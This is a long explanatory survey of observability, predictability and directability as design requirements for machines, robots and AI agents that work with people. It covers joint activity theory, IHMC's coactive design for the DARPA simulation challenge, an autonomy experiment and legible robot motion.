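# Observability, predictability and directability as requirements for AI agents that work alongside people

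## Where the three requirements come from and what they mean

Observability, predictability and directability are requirements that researchers place on machines that work alongside people. A machine meets them if its human partners can see its state and intent, foresee its actions well enough to plan their own, and redirect it when circumstances change. The requirements come from cognitive systems engineering, the study of people and machines as one system doing mental work together, mostly in settings where errors are dangerous. Early work dealt with cockpits and industrial control rooms, and later work with robots. Language models can now carry out long tasks with software tools, and some researchers want to apply the older findings about teamwork to them. It is an open question whether the three requirements are a sound design target for such systems.

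### Joint activity

The requirements grew out of a theory of joint activity, meaning a sustained series of actions in which what each party does depends on what the other does. Herbert Clark developed the theory in linguistics to explain what two people must do to keep up a conversation. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) extended it to relay races, highway traffic and football coaching in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*. They set two conditions for joint activity, that the parties intend to work together and that their work is interdependent. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms do not meet these conditions, and neither do two researchers who each write half a paper separately and then join the halves.

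Their everyday example is a convoy of two cars. Bob wants to drive home from a party but does not know the way. Alice does, and she is going somewhere near his home, so Bob can follow her. But if Alice does not know he is behind her, she may run a red light or speed through traffic and lose him. Once they have agreed to drive together, Alice slows down, pays more attention and passes up a shorter but more complicated route. The agreement also affects how each driver interprets the other's behavior. If Bob is unsure whether Alice has agreed, a series of side streets may persuade him that she is lost, and he may stop following her. Alice may take a single wrong turn by Bob as a sign that he now knows his way.

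Klein and colleagues call such an agreement, which is usually tacit, the basic compact. Each party relaxes some short-term goals for the sake of the shared work, as Alice does with the shorter route. Each also agrees to be reasonably predictable, to repair misunderstandings, and to tell the other before dropping out. The parties have to keep renewing the compact, and its strength varies. International peacekeeping missions, for example, may struggle to maintain it, and some teams choose simpler plans because they know they cannot manage complex interactions.

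Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and that bear on the work, and it lets them coordinate with little effort. In one brain operation, the patient's heart rate fell while the senior anesthesiologist was out of the room. The resident treated the problem and paged the senior doctor, but the treatment overshot and the heart began beating too fast. The senior doctor glanced at the monitors on the way in and remarked on the fast rate. The resident replied that it was better than a slow one. Outsiders would not have understood this exchange, but it corrected the senior doctor's picture of events and let the two start looking for the cause of the original fall. Klein and colleagues treat common ground as a continuing process of testing and repair, since people never hold exactly the same knowledge. Besides common ground, they require that the parties be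 able to predict and redirect one another.

### From ten challenges to three requirements

Research on automation had already produced a similar pair of requirements, observability and directability. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) objected to blaming "human error" whenever people and machines fail together. They argued that many systems that combine people and machines work only because the people make up for uncommunicative and uncooperative machines. They asked designers to build in observability and directability from the beginning. Their definition of observability covered what the machine would do next as well as what it was doing now, so it already included much of predictability.

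In 2004, Klein, Woods and three co-authors set out ten challenges for making automation a "team player". In 2014, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues settled on three requirements, observability, predictability and directability, and showed how the ten challenges related to them. Their paper, *Coactive Design*, presents a method for building robots that work with people, which they tried in a robotics competition. They define each requirement as applying to both the person and the robot, because joint activity places demands on both.

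Observability means making the relevant parts of one's state, knowledge and intent visible to partners, and being able to notice and interpret their signals. A message that nobody notices therefore does not make an agent observable. Software engineers use the word more narrowly, for the logs and traces from which they reconstruct what a program did. A complete log can give them everything they need without helping a partner who needed the information earlier.

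Predictability means acting so that others can reasonably rely on one's actions when they plan their own. Its complement is taking others' likely actions into account. Roboticists distinguish between motion that matches an observer's expectation and motion that lets an observer infer the goal, but Johnson and colleagues put both under predictability for simplicity.

Directability means being able to direct others' behavior and being open to their direction. It includes commands and task assignments, as well as milder influences such as suggestions and warnings. The 2004 challenge of the same name covered only people directing machines.

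| Challenge of 2004 | Its place among the requirements of 2014 |
|---|---|
| 1. Entering into a basic compact | Predictability, through agreements made in advance |
| 2. Adequate models of the other participants | Predictability |
| 3. Mutual predictability | Predictability |
| 4. Directability | Directability |
| 5. Revealing status and intentions | Observability |
| 6. Interpreting signals | Observability |
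| 7. Negotiating goals | Directability, as a mutual form of it |
| 8. A collaborative approach to planning and autonomy | Runs through the whole method |
| 9. Managing attention | Observability |
| 10. Controlling the costs of joint activity | Not directly addressed |

Reducing the theory to three requirements left some of it out. The basic compact survives mainly as an aid to prediction, and no separate requirement covers the duty to give notice before dropping out, which Alice and Bob rely on. The requirements also leave out the time and effort that coordination takes, although Johnson and colleagues say that their analysis helps designers put effort where it is most likely to help. Signals, confirmations and pauses all take time, so a machine could meet all three requirements and still leave its partners slower than they would have been without it.

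Johnson and colleagues support their choice of requirements with a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen of scientists who worked remotely with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, were puzzled by some of its decisions, and had no authority over some of its actions. The study did not use the three terms, and Johnson and colleagues matched its findings to them afterwards. The match shows that the terms describe real problems, but not whether meeting the requirements would have solved them.

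### Hard and soft interdependence

How observable, predictable and directable a machine must be depends on what the people and machines doing the work need from one another. Johnson and colleagues begin with capacity, meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that a person or machine needs to do an activity competently alone. A person or machine that lacks some of that capacity has a hard dependency, which means the work cannot go ahead without help. For example, a cargo car cannot move without an engine, and the engine needs the car to hold the freight.

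Soft dependencies are optional. Each party could manage alone, but help would make the work faster or more reliable. Examples include telling a colleague that one is running late, warning them to watch a step, or mentioning that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues define interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that the parties rely on to manage hard and soft dependencies in joint activity. They add that great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle soft interdependence, but they offer no measurements to support this.

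A relationship that meets one need tends to create another. A blind person who gets a guide dog gains help with navigation but now has to control where the dog goes. Something similar happens when a designer gives a person's task to a machine. The belief that the machine can take the person's place without changing the rest of the work is called the substitution myth. Johnson and colleagues take the term from Christoffersen and Woods and conclude that designers should evaluate any mechanism they add in the context of the entire system, because it may have changed what people need to see or control elsewhere.

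They also limit how much support to build. The designer's goal is sufficient observability, predictability and directability for the relationships that the work needs. Too much information can be as big a problem as too little. A machine can therefore be called "observable" only for a particular task and division of roles, since a display that is ample in one job may be inadequate in the next.

### Deriving the requirements from a task

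Johnson and colleagues illustrate the derivation with a robot from a 2001 thesis by the roboticist Terrence Fong. The robot can avoid obstacles by itself, but it is not fully reliable at judging whether an obstacle is passable. A person looking at the same scene can often tell.

The designer first breaks the task into parts and lists the capacities each part requires. The designer then rates each possible performer as capable, capable but imperfectly reliable, partly capable, or incapable. Each possible helper is also rated, by whether it could supply something the performer lacks, raise reliability, improve efficiency, or contribute nothing. In Fong's case, the robot can interpret obstacles, but not with perfect reliability, and the person can make it more reliable. This dependency is soft, so the designer can choose whether to support it.

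Suppose the designer decides to let a person help the robot interpret obstacles. The person must see an obstacle to interpret it, which requires observability. The person's answer must be able to change what the robot does, which requires directability. The person must also be able to count on the robot to ask for help before it proceeds, which requires predictability. Fong met all three requirements with a handheld computer that displayed an image of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question whenever the robot was uncertain. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself. Johnson and colleagues say this solution was clearly sufficient, but that others would also have worked.

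All three requirements follow from the decision to let the person help. If the designer had programmed the robot to steer around every doubtful object, none of them would have arisen. One weak point in the example is that the robot sends its question only when it registers uncertainty. If it confidently mistakes a boulder for a bush, the person never receives the image, and even a good display and answer button make no difference.

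### The dispute over levels of automation

An older approach to the same design problem is to decide how much of a task the machine should do. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale of automation, from full human control to a machine that decides and acts alone. At the time, according to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, people tended to think of a system as either automated or not. Later versions of the scale rate automation separately for gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

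Critics, including Bradshaw, have called such scales unscientific and unhelpful, saying that they fix the division of labor and treat people and machines as interchangeable. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on people working with AI, presents a defense by David Kaber and Mica Endsley. They argue that levels give the vague word "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and let researchers study systematically how automation affects people's awareness, workload and performance. They also argue that levels can change while a system is running, so they need not be fixed, and that every designer of automation has to make the choices that levels describe. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also defends the approach and argues that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the model can address some of the doubts about its use in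 design. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* responds to the complaint that the original scale gave designers no guidance by saying that it was never meant to.

Defenders of levels of automation can cite the "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves performance when all goes well but may worsen it when something fails. The effect was found in a statistical summary of 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that only four of the 18 used participants other than students. They examined those four along with their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators. Routine performance rose with the degree of automation in one of the five studies, fell in another and showed no relationship in three. These results are too limited to establish a different pattern among professionals, but they weaken the case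 for using the levels to predict what will happen in a cockpit or control room.

Practitioners have had mixed experiences with levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 US aviation report on airlines that had written strict levels into their policies. Several dropped them after some time in operation, because pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions independently, in combinations that do not fall into ordered levels. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. Carmakers, however, use an official six-level scale. Sheridan has since doubted that dividing functions between people and machines can become a science. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes his view that the design of large systems will remain mostly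 a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

Johnson and colleagues reply that assigning tasks leaves out the coordination between them. They take this point from the organization theorists March and Simon, who observed that coordination problems drop out of the assignment problem if one takes it literally. In Fong's example, a designer given only the rule that the person has the final say on obstacles would not know that the person needs a picture, or when the robot should send it.

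But the two approaches overlap more than the dispute suggests. Someone had to decide that the robot would drive and the person would interpret before any requirement followed, and the analysis that Johnson and colleagues recommend includes listing possible role assignments after the designer has broken down the task. Kaber and Endsley are right that assigning roles is unavoidable. Their side also has evidence that people who oversee a reliable machine turn to other work, a problem that observability alone does not solve. The National Academies warn that greater transparency helps only once a person's attention is on the system. Managing attention was the ninth of the 2004 challenges, but it is easy to overlook when it is only one part of a definition.

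### The objection to "teammate"

Some researchers accept much of this but think the language of teams is a mistake. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman takes up the ten challenges in a book excerpt, *Hitting the Books*. He grants that a perfect teammate sounds appealing but asks, "will users be misled, deceived, and disappointed?" He says human teammates are very different from computers and prefers the term "tele-bots", which suggests devices under human control. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass had made a related argument in 2007. They doubted that people would accept robots as teammates if the robots lacked humanlike mental models and a sense of self. The National Academies list Klein, Feltovich and Woods, three of the people behind the joint activity theory, among those who have made similar points.

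The National Academies nevertheless keep the team metaphor. Their committee grants that current AI falls well short of an effective teammate, and defines a team by what each member must do, know and contribute. The committee notes that soldiers have long worked with dogs and other animals, so a team need not consist only of people. Team members also need not have equal authority, and the committee reports general agreement in the field that a person should be in charge. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, find the choice between "tool" and "teammate" unproductive and propose "sidekick" instead.

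Most of the framework applies whether or not a machine counts as a teammate. A person may need to see what a tele-bot is doing, foresee its next movement and stop it, whatever its designers call it. Hard and soft dependencies, the sufficiency rule and the obstacle example do not require a teammate either. Nor does the less familiar half of directability, in which the machine influences the person, as an ordinary warning light does. The basic compact is harder to apply without a teammate because it requires an intention to work together and a commitment to give notice before leaving. If a machine has neither, its designers must supply a substitute, such as an alarm that sounds before the automation disengages. Shneiderman's objection is also relevant to predictability, because people who take a machine for a colleague may expect it to behave like one, and they will sometimes be wrong.

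### AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Each use of a tool, such as running a command, opening a page or sending a message, is a tool call. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal assistant with access to its user's calendar and email. The user asks it to organize a busy week. Moving a routine appointment without asking may be fine, but canceling an important meeting may not be, and the user has probably never said which changes need approval. The assistant stops being useful if it asks for confirmation at every step, but if it asks too rarely, it will eventually do something the user did not expect.

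Mirsky and colleagues argue that problems like this one are old. Researchers on adjustable autonomy have studied when a system should act, ask, wait or hand over control, weighing the quality of a decision against delay and the disruption of interrupting someone. Teamwork researchers developed ways to represent who is responsible for a subtask and what should happen when a participant cannot complete it. Language models have made agents far easier to talk to, but a fluent exchange does not show that the agent and the user understand the task in the same way, or that the user has delegated what the agent then does. Mirsky and colleagues therefore want to combine the flexibility of language models with the explicit mechanisms of the older work. They caution that guarantees proved for those mechanisms can fail when a language model misinterprets an instruction, information is missing or a tool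 has an unexpected effect.

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, are less confident that the older theory will apply to AI agents. They identify three ways in which these agents are open-ended. An agent's course of action takes shape during the task, so nobody can fully specify it beforehand. Its explanations and reports can be fluent without having a firm basis in evidence. The agent can also change between sessions because the developer has updated the model, altered its instructions or given it more tools, sometimes without the user's knowledge. Such changes make the agent harder to predict, since a user's past experience with it may be a poor guide to how it will behave now.

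An open-ended course of action also makes the sufficiency rule hard to apply. Fong's robot had one doubtful judgment to share with a person, so a designer could list what that person needed to see and control. No such list can be complete for an agent that may write code and then negotiate a delivery date. Lou and colleagues go further and suggest that people may share an agent's understanding of a task and still lose real oversight of it. They base this on argument and did not run an experiment of their own.

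## A rescue robot designed around the three requirements

In 2013, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition to spur development of robots that could help people after disasters. It took place entirely in simulation, and 26 teams from eight countries qualified. The winning team came from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), where Johnson and Bradshaw worked. The team used Johnson and Bradshaw's method, coactive design, to decide what the robot and its operator would need from each other.

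### The competition

Every team controlled the same simulated humanoid robot, Atlas, which had 28 powered joints, a stereo camera and a laser range finder. In the first task, the robot walked across mud, hills and debris. In the second, it picked up a hose, attached it to a spigot and turned a valve. In the third, it climbed into a vehicle, drove along a road with turns and obstacles, and got out again. Each team had to complete five versions of each task within 56 hours, with 30 minutes for each attempt. DARPA kept the details of each version secret and varied things like the position and color of objects and how hard the valve was to turn.

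The operator was remote and knew only what the interface showed. DARPA imposed a network delay of at least 500 milliseconds. It also limited bandwidth and ranked teams partly on how little they used, to encourage robots that could work alone. IHMC accepted a bandwidth penalty to keep the operator involved. It came first with 52 of a possible 60 points, ahead of Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 34.

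### The interdependence analysis table

Johnson and colleagues rate performers and supporters as they did for Fong's robot, and record the ratings in what they call an interdependence analysis table. Each row covers a capacity that one part of the task requires. Four colors stand for the ratings, and their meanings differ for performers and supporters.

| Color | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
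| Green | Can do it alone, like a robot that finds its way around an office | Could make the work more efficient, for example by finding the shortest route |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability, like a robot that sometimes fails to recognize a coffee mug | Could make the work more reliable, for example by helping to identify the mug |
| Orange | Can do only some of it, like a robot that can lift no more than 50 pounds | Could supply what the performer lacks, for example by helping to lift a heavier load |
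| Red | Cannot do it, like a robot with no means of opening a door | Cannot help |

A supporter colored orange indicates a hard dependency, and one colored yellow or green indicates a soft dependency. Red means the performer must manage alone. The double meaning of the colors takes time to learn. In *Coactive Design in Systems Engineering*, a thesis on search and rescue, Tai (2021) recommends exploring a version of the table that does not depend on color.

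For picking up the hose, IHMC considered having the robot perform a step with the operator's support, or having the operator perform it with the robot's support. Four of the steps led to quite different decisions.

| Step | Robot | Operator | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executing footsteps | Must keep its balance while walking | Can contribute little, because of the delay | Put a large effort into reliable walking software |
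| Recognizing the hose | Cannot | Can do it easily from video | Leave it to the operator |
| Positioning the hand | Can, but not always reliably | Can, but not always reliably | Let either do it, with help from the other |
| Verifying the grasp | Cannot | Can, with a suitable view | Provide that view |

The designers then worked out what each arrangement required. To verify the grasp, the operator must be able to see both the hand and the hose, which is a requirement for observability. If the operator recognizes the hose, they need a way to give the robot its position and orientation so that the robot can walk up to it, which is a requirement for directability. Help with positioning the hand also requires predictability, because the operator must know where the arm is about to go to correct it in time. The footsteps produced no such requirements, because an operator who saw the robot start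 to topple could not have reacted soon enough to save it.

The ratings depend on what the team has already built. The operator could recognize the hose only because IHMC had by then made a basic interface that showed video. Johnson and colleagues therefore expect designers to revise the table throughout development.

### The operator's interface

IHMC's interface showed a three-dimensional model of the robot and its surroundings, updated from the robot's own estimates of its position. The left side showed live video from the robot's viewpoint, set inside the model, and the right side showed a third-person view that the operator could turn to any angle. The third-person view provided the observability needed to verify a grasp, because the robot's hand covered the hose when picking it up from a table. The operator changed the angle an average of 34 times during the hose tasks and used the third-person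 view for 87 percent of the commands issued through the two views.

The operator could also place virtual objects in the model and drag them into position. The operator lined up a virtual hose with the real one in the video, and the robot's software used the virtual hose's location to plan footsteps. As errors built up in the robot's estimate of its own position, the virtual hose visibly drifted away from the real one. This let the operator observe an error inside the robot's software and correct it by dragging the virtual hose back. The operator made 34 such adjustments in the five hose runs, and Johnson and colleagues say that uncorrected errors could easily have made a run fail.

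A virtual arm served all three requirements. Before the real arm moved, the interface displayed the intended pose, in green if the arm could reach it and in red if it could not. This made the arm's limits observable and its next movement predictable. To direct the arm, the operator could drag the virtual hand to where the real one should go, which was much easier than setting six joints individually.

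The operator used the virtual arm for 99 percent of the arm commands in the hose runs. IHMC also kept direct control of each joint as an option, and three of the five runs would have failed without it. A designer who looked only at how often the operator used each control might have removed the joint control.

### The recorded script

The team also tried to automate the grasping and lifting steps of the hose task. It recorded the actions of a successful attempt as a script and had the robot play them back. The robot could not verify its grasp, and the operator had no chance to check it once the script was running. After "many frustrating failures", the team gave up on this version.

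The next version played the script one step at a time and displayed each action before the robot carried it out. The operator could now check the grasp and anticipate mistakes, but could only correct them by abandoning the script and recording a new one. Because the robot did not always position its hand correctly, the operator had to do this too often for the script to be useful. In the final version, the operator could pause the script and modify, repeat or skip any action.

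During the competition's five hose runs, the operator used an average of ten scripts per run, and half of the scripts ran without intervention. In each run, the operator paused scripts about nine times to check progress and corrected about seven actions. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed to do their task, and the operator recovered from all eight by trying again, making adjustments or using a different approach.

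Johnson and colleagues do not say how often the two earlier versions failed, so nobody can calculate how much the redesign helped. The team first gave the operator a preview, which supplied observability and predictability, but found that this was not enough without directability. According to the final figures, the operator did not have to supervise every script equally closely.

### Other explanations for the win

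Winning a competition is weak evidence for a design method. IHMC may have had better engineers or a better operator, and it had worked hard on its walking software. Its robot fell 12 times, tied for the fewest among the nine teams in the published results. Worcester's robot also fell 12 times but scored 13 points fewer, which suggests that steady walking does not explain the whole lead. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same mechanisms without their method. One team's success cannot establish their claim that the method makes such results repeatable.

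Events within the runs are better evidence for the mechanisms. They include the failed scripts, the three runs that needed direct control of the joints, and an incident in a driving task. The car left the road on a sharp turn and had to back up to avoid a building. The robot's automatic routine for engaging reverse failed because the jolt had moved the robot out of position. The robot would have been stuck with that routine alone, but the operator could see what was wrong and put the car into reverse another way.

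Keeping the operator involved seems to have caused little loss of speed and required little extra bandwidth. Among the nine ranked teams, IHMC came third on DARPA's measure of time saved and fourth on its measure of bandwidth saved. The team had only nine months to prepare, and it saved development time by leaving hose recognition to the operator and not developing automatic obstacle avoidance for walking. In exchange, the team accepted that the robot would depend on its link to the operator. Atlas could not find the hose or tell whether it was holding it on its own, so it could not have finished the hose task if the link had failed.

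IHMC later took second place in the 2015 finals of the wider DARPA Robotics Challenge, which used physical robots. *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity*, an account by the method's developers, reports that they used the tables extensively in the challenge, including for a task that involved crossing rough terrain. They found the tables effective at identifying what the robot and its operator both needed to know. The second result makes it less likely that the first was a fluke, but neither result shows how much was due to the method and how much to the team's skill.

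### An experiment on autonomy

A controlled experiment can separate some of these factors. Before the competition, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, tested what happens when a software teammate becomes more autonomous but no better at coordinating. They expected the person to have less work but more trouble following what the teammate was doing. They predicted that at some point this difficulty would outweigh the benefit of the reduced workload.

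The 24 participants were students at Delft University of Technology. Each played a computer game with a software agent, working together to collect colored blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. Neither player could see the other, or any blocks outside the room it was in. The researchers programmed the agent to remember everything it had seen and never make a mistake, so that misplaced trust in a faulty machine could not explain the results. The agent reported when it had finished an assigned task and communicated nothing else. Each participant played under all four conditions.

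| Condition | Decisions left to the person | What the agent did by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | All | Single actions, such as entering a room |
| Combined actions | All | Short sequences, such as going to a room and entering it |
| Automatic search | Which color to find or deliver | Also chose which rooms to search |
| Full autonomy | None after the starting command | The whole task |

As the agent became more autonomous, participants gave fewer commands and ranked it as less demanding to work with. They also ranked themselves as less aware of what it was doing and would do next. Both trends in the rankings were statistically significant.

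The results for performance are less clear. Average completion time improved up to a point and then worsened, as predicted, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.20). Times varied by about 160 seconds from one run to the next, while a typical coordination error, such as both players going after the same block, might waste 30 seconds. The researchers also note that full autonomy did not produce the fastest time for 83 percent of the 24 participants. That is two people more than the 75 percent or so expected if the four conditions had made no difference.

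The errors support the prediction more strongly. The agent blocked the person from entering a room far more often under full autonomy than in any other condition. The players also wasted effort when both held blocks of the same color, and almost all of that time was under full autonomy. Players lost only ten blocks in the whole experiment, five of them under full autonomy and three in the manual condition, where the person had the most work to do. Participants preferred to play again with the automatic-search agent, and 63 percent thought it had made the best team, compared with 17 percent for the fully autonomous agent.

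Effort was duplicated because the fully autonomous agent, the only one that could decide which color to go after, did not tell its partner its choice. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, had argued that a single scale of autonomy hides important differences between automating an action and automating a decision, and between one kind of action and another. The experiment supports this, although the researchers ranked their own conditions on such a scale. Letting the agent choose where to search did little harm, but collisions occurred when it could also choose a color without telling anyone.

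The experiment had no condition in which a fully autonomous agent told the person which color it would fetch. It therefore shows that autonomy without communication can cause errors, but it did not test whether communication would have prevented them. In *RT4T*, a later account, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues count completion time among the measures on which performance eventually fell, even though they again report that the differences were not significant.

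That account also describes a smaller study that suggests what the agent should have communicated. Twelve people played the same game in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. About 60 percent of what they said was progress updates and information about where blocks were, none of which they needed to finish the game. When the order of the blocks mattered little, players mostly discussed locations and who would do what. As the required order became more complex, they talked more about progress, such as saying they had picked up a certain block. People evidently find such messages worth the effort, but the study did not measure how much faster the messages made them.

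### Joint activity graphs

An interdependence analysis table helps designers decide what a robot should share, but programmers still have to build those decisions into its software. Researchers at IHMC later developed a way to do this, the joint activity graph, which they present in *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022). The graph describes shared work in a form that a computer can execute. It breaks an activity into smaller ones, each with its own inputs and outputs, and a rule called a synthesis function specifies how the results combine. Going to lunch, for example, consists of eating and paying, and it succeeds only if both succeed. Links called bindings specify which activity's output another activity needs as an input.

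The bindings help determine who should be told what. In the hose task, the hose's position would be an output of recognizing the hose and an input to positioning the hand. If the position changed, the software could identify the hand movement as the affected activity and inform whoever was responsible for it. The agent in the block game had no comparable way to work out that its choice of color mattered to its partner.

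How finely programmers divide an activity also determines where a partner can step in. *Interdependence design principles in practice* uses grabbing an object as an example. People do this so reliably that they can treat it as one step. A machine may need help finding the object or choosing an angle of approach, so its programmers should represent those as separate steps that others can see and influence. IHMC's first script instead combined grasping and lifting into one block, and the operator could not intervene partway through.

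Robot programmers often use behavior trees, which also divide a task into parts but were designed for a single machine. The software typically runs through the tree several times a second without keeping a record of its state, and the tree does not show how information passes between the parts. A joint activity graph responds to events and shows how information flows, so people can trace why the machine changed course. Interruptions matter for directability, and Johnson and colleagues list them as built into the graphs and missing from behavior trees, but this comparison comes from presentation slides by the graphs' own developers.

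They tried the graphs in a version of capture the flag, in simulation and with physical machines. Drones searched for the other side's flag, carried stationary ground devices into position as mines, and disabled enemy drones by outnumbering them. Each machine made its own decisions with limited vision and no central controller, and the graphs let the teams adapt when circumstances or team membership changed. The players were all machines, so the game mainly tested how well they coordinated with one another. A human partner would also have had to notice and understand what they communicated.

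## Robot motion that shows where the robot is heading

IHMC's operator knew where the robot's arm would go next because a screen displayed the pose in advance. Someone who clears a table alongside a robot usually has no such display and must work out what the robot is reaching for by watching its arm. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguished two qualities that such a person might want in the robot's motion. Motion is predictable when it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible when an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. The paper found that the two can conflict, although roboticists had often assumed that predictable motion would also be legible. "Predictability" in Johnson and colleagues' broader sense covers both.

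Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare predictable and legible motion to handwriting. People keep a diary in their usual hand, as anyone who knows them would expect, but they write more carefully when someone else has to read the page. Similarly, when a robot reaches for one of two bottles that stand close together, people expect a straight reach, but for much of the way it could end at either bottle. If the arm swings out to the right, an observer can soon tell that the robot is reaching for the right-hand bottle, although the swing would look odd to someone who already knew that. When the bottles are far apart, a direct reach is both predictable and legible because it points to only one of them.

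### From path cost to legibility

The model starts with a cost for every possible path, such as its length. The cost represents whatever the observer expects the robot to keep low. Psychologists have found that people, including infants, interpret what others do as efficient pursuit of a goal, and that they extend this to robots. The most predictable path is therefore the cheapest one, and predictability falls exponentially as the cost C rises:

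predictability = exp(−C)

An observer who does not know the goal has to reason in the opposite direction, from the movement so far to the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa treat this as Bayesian inference. The probability of a goal depends on how likely it seemed beforehand, which is its prior, and on how likely the robot would be to start this way if it had that goal. To estimate how likely such a start is, they consider all the paths from the starting point to the goal and ask what share of them begin with the movement so far. Each path counts in proportion to exp(−C), so a wasteful path is unlikely but still possible. Adding up every path is too hard for a robot arm, so they approximate each sum by its cheapest path. This leaves a short formula:

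probability of a goal ∝ prior × exp(−detour)

The detour is the extra cost of reaching the goal by way of the movement so far. It equals the cost of that movement, plus the lowest cost from the current position to the goal, minus the lowest cost from the start to the goal. A final step scales the results so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

The legibility score is an average of the true goal's probability over the whole movement, with more weight on the earlier moments:

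legibility = ∫ P(t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

P(t) is the probability of the true goal at time t. The weight f(t) can be T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. With this weight, the probability one second into a ten-second reach counts nine times as much as the probability at nine seconds.

To plan a legible movement, the software starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score. With two goals, the path bends away from the wrong one. Animators deliberately exaggerate movements for the same reason, but in Dragan and Srinivasa's software the exaggeration followed from the formula and was not programmed in.

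### A worked example

Suppose a robot's hand starts at (0,0), its true goal is at (1,5), and a rival goal is at (−1,5). Each goal is 5.10 units away, both seem equally likely at first, and cost equals path length. The table compares three paths for the first two units of movement, each followed by a straight line to the true goal.

| Position after two units | Detour if heading for the true goal | Detour if heading for the rival | Probability of the true goal | Increase in total path length |
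|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.39, 1.96), on the straight path | 0 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0% |
| (1.2, 1.6), a swing to the right | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 6% |
| (2, 0), directly sideways | 2.00 | 2.73 | 0.68 | 39% |

On the straight path, the hand has made no detour toward the true goal. The rival goal is still 3.34 units away, so reaching it by this route would take 5.34 units instead of 5.10, a detour of 0.24. The goals therefore have weights of exp(0) = 1 and exp(−0.24) = 0.78, and the true goal's share is 1 ÷ 1.78, or 0.56. The observer can do little better than guess, even though the hand has covered almost two-fifths of the distance.

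Swinging to the right makes the whole path 6 percent longer and raises the probability by about ten percentage points. Moving directly sideways makes the path 39 percent longer but adds only two more points. A slight departure from the efficient path therefore provides most of the benefit, and a larger one adds too much distance for the little it gains. The exact probabilities depend on how strongly the observer reacts to wasted distance. If each unit counted double, the three probabilities would be 0.62, 0.78 and 0.81, which follow much the same pattern.

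The sideways movement also shows a weakness in the model. It is a detour of at least two units for either goal, but the formula still divides all the probability between the two goals because it does not include the possibility that the robot is doing something else.

### Tests with observers

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to find out whether the conflict occurs in practice. The participants watched videos of a reach for one of two objects that stood close together. Some saw a moving dot, some a two-armed robot called HERB, and some a person. To measure predictability, the researchers asked participants to draw the path they expected and then rate how well the video matched it on a seven-point scale. To measure legibility, they asked other participants to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal.

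Participants rated the predictable path 0.8 points closer to their expectations than the legible one. On a measure that combined speed and correctness, the legible path scored 6.75 and the predictable path 5.73, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant, but the choice of path accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in each measure.

HERB was an exception, because its supposedly predictable path matched people's expectations no better than its legible one. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought its big hand would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. The formula requires a cost function that the observer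 shares, and for a complicated robot there may be no single function that all observers share.

A second experiment tested how much exaggeration is useful. With two goals, the software can always raise the legibility score by moving the path further from the other goal, so the path can become arbitrarily strange. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited the path's cost and called the paths within the limit a trust region. Cost here depended on the square of the speed, so the limits do not translate into path lengths. They tested seven limits with 297 people, ranging from no exaggeration to a great deal. Legibility rose until the limit reached 40 and then stopped improving. This time the choice of path explained about 20 percent of the variation.

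Legibility did not fall significantly at the largest limit, 320, although the researchers had expected it to. Most of those who saw the extreme path answered either at once or near the end, which suggested that the middle of the movement had confused some of them. In a follow-up, 90 people watched only the first half of a path, guessed the goal and rated their confidence. Confidence, which counted against participants who guessed wrong, was highest at a limit of 40. People who saw the extreme path were also more likely to believe that the robot was heading for neither object, a possibility that the formula leaves out.

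### Working with the robot

Telling where a robot is heading is easier while watching a video than while doing a job, so Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people prepare tea orders with help from the robot HERB. The robot fetched one of four colored cups, and the participant collected the matching ingredients from color-coded bins. The sooner participants could tell which cup the robot was reaching for, the sooner they could start. Each of the 18 participants worked with three kinds of motion: legible, predictable, and functional, meaning that the robot only had to reach the cup and avoid collisions. All movements took the same time. The main test was the third of four orders, when the possible cups were close together and far from the robot.

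On that order, participants identified the cup 33 percent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. They took much longer with functional motion than with either, but the researchers had deliberately chosen the least legible examples of it. On the first order, when the cups were far apart, legible and predictable motion worked equally well.

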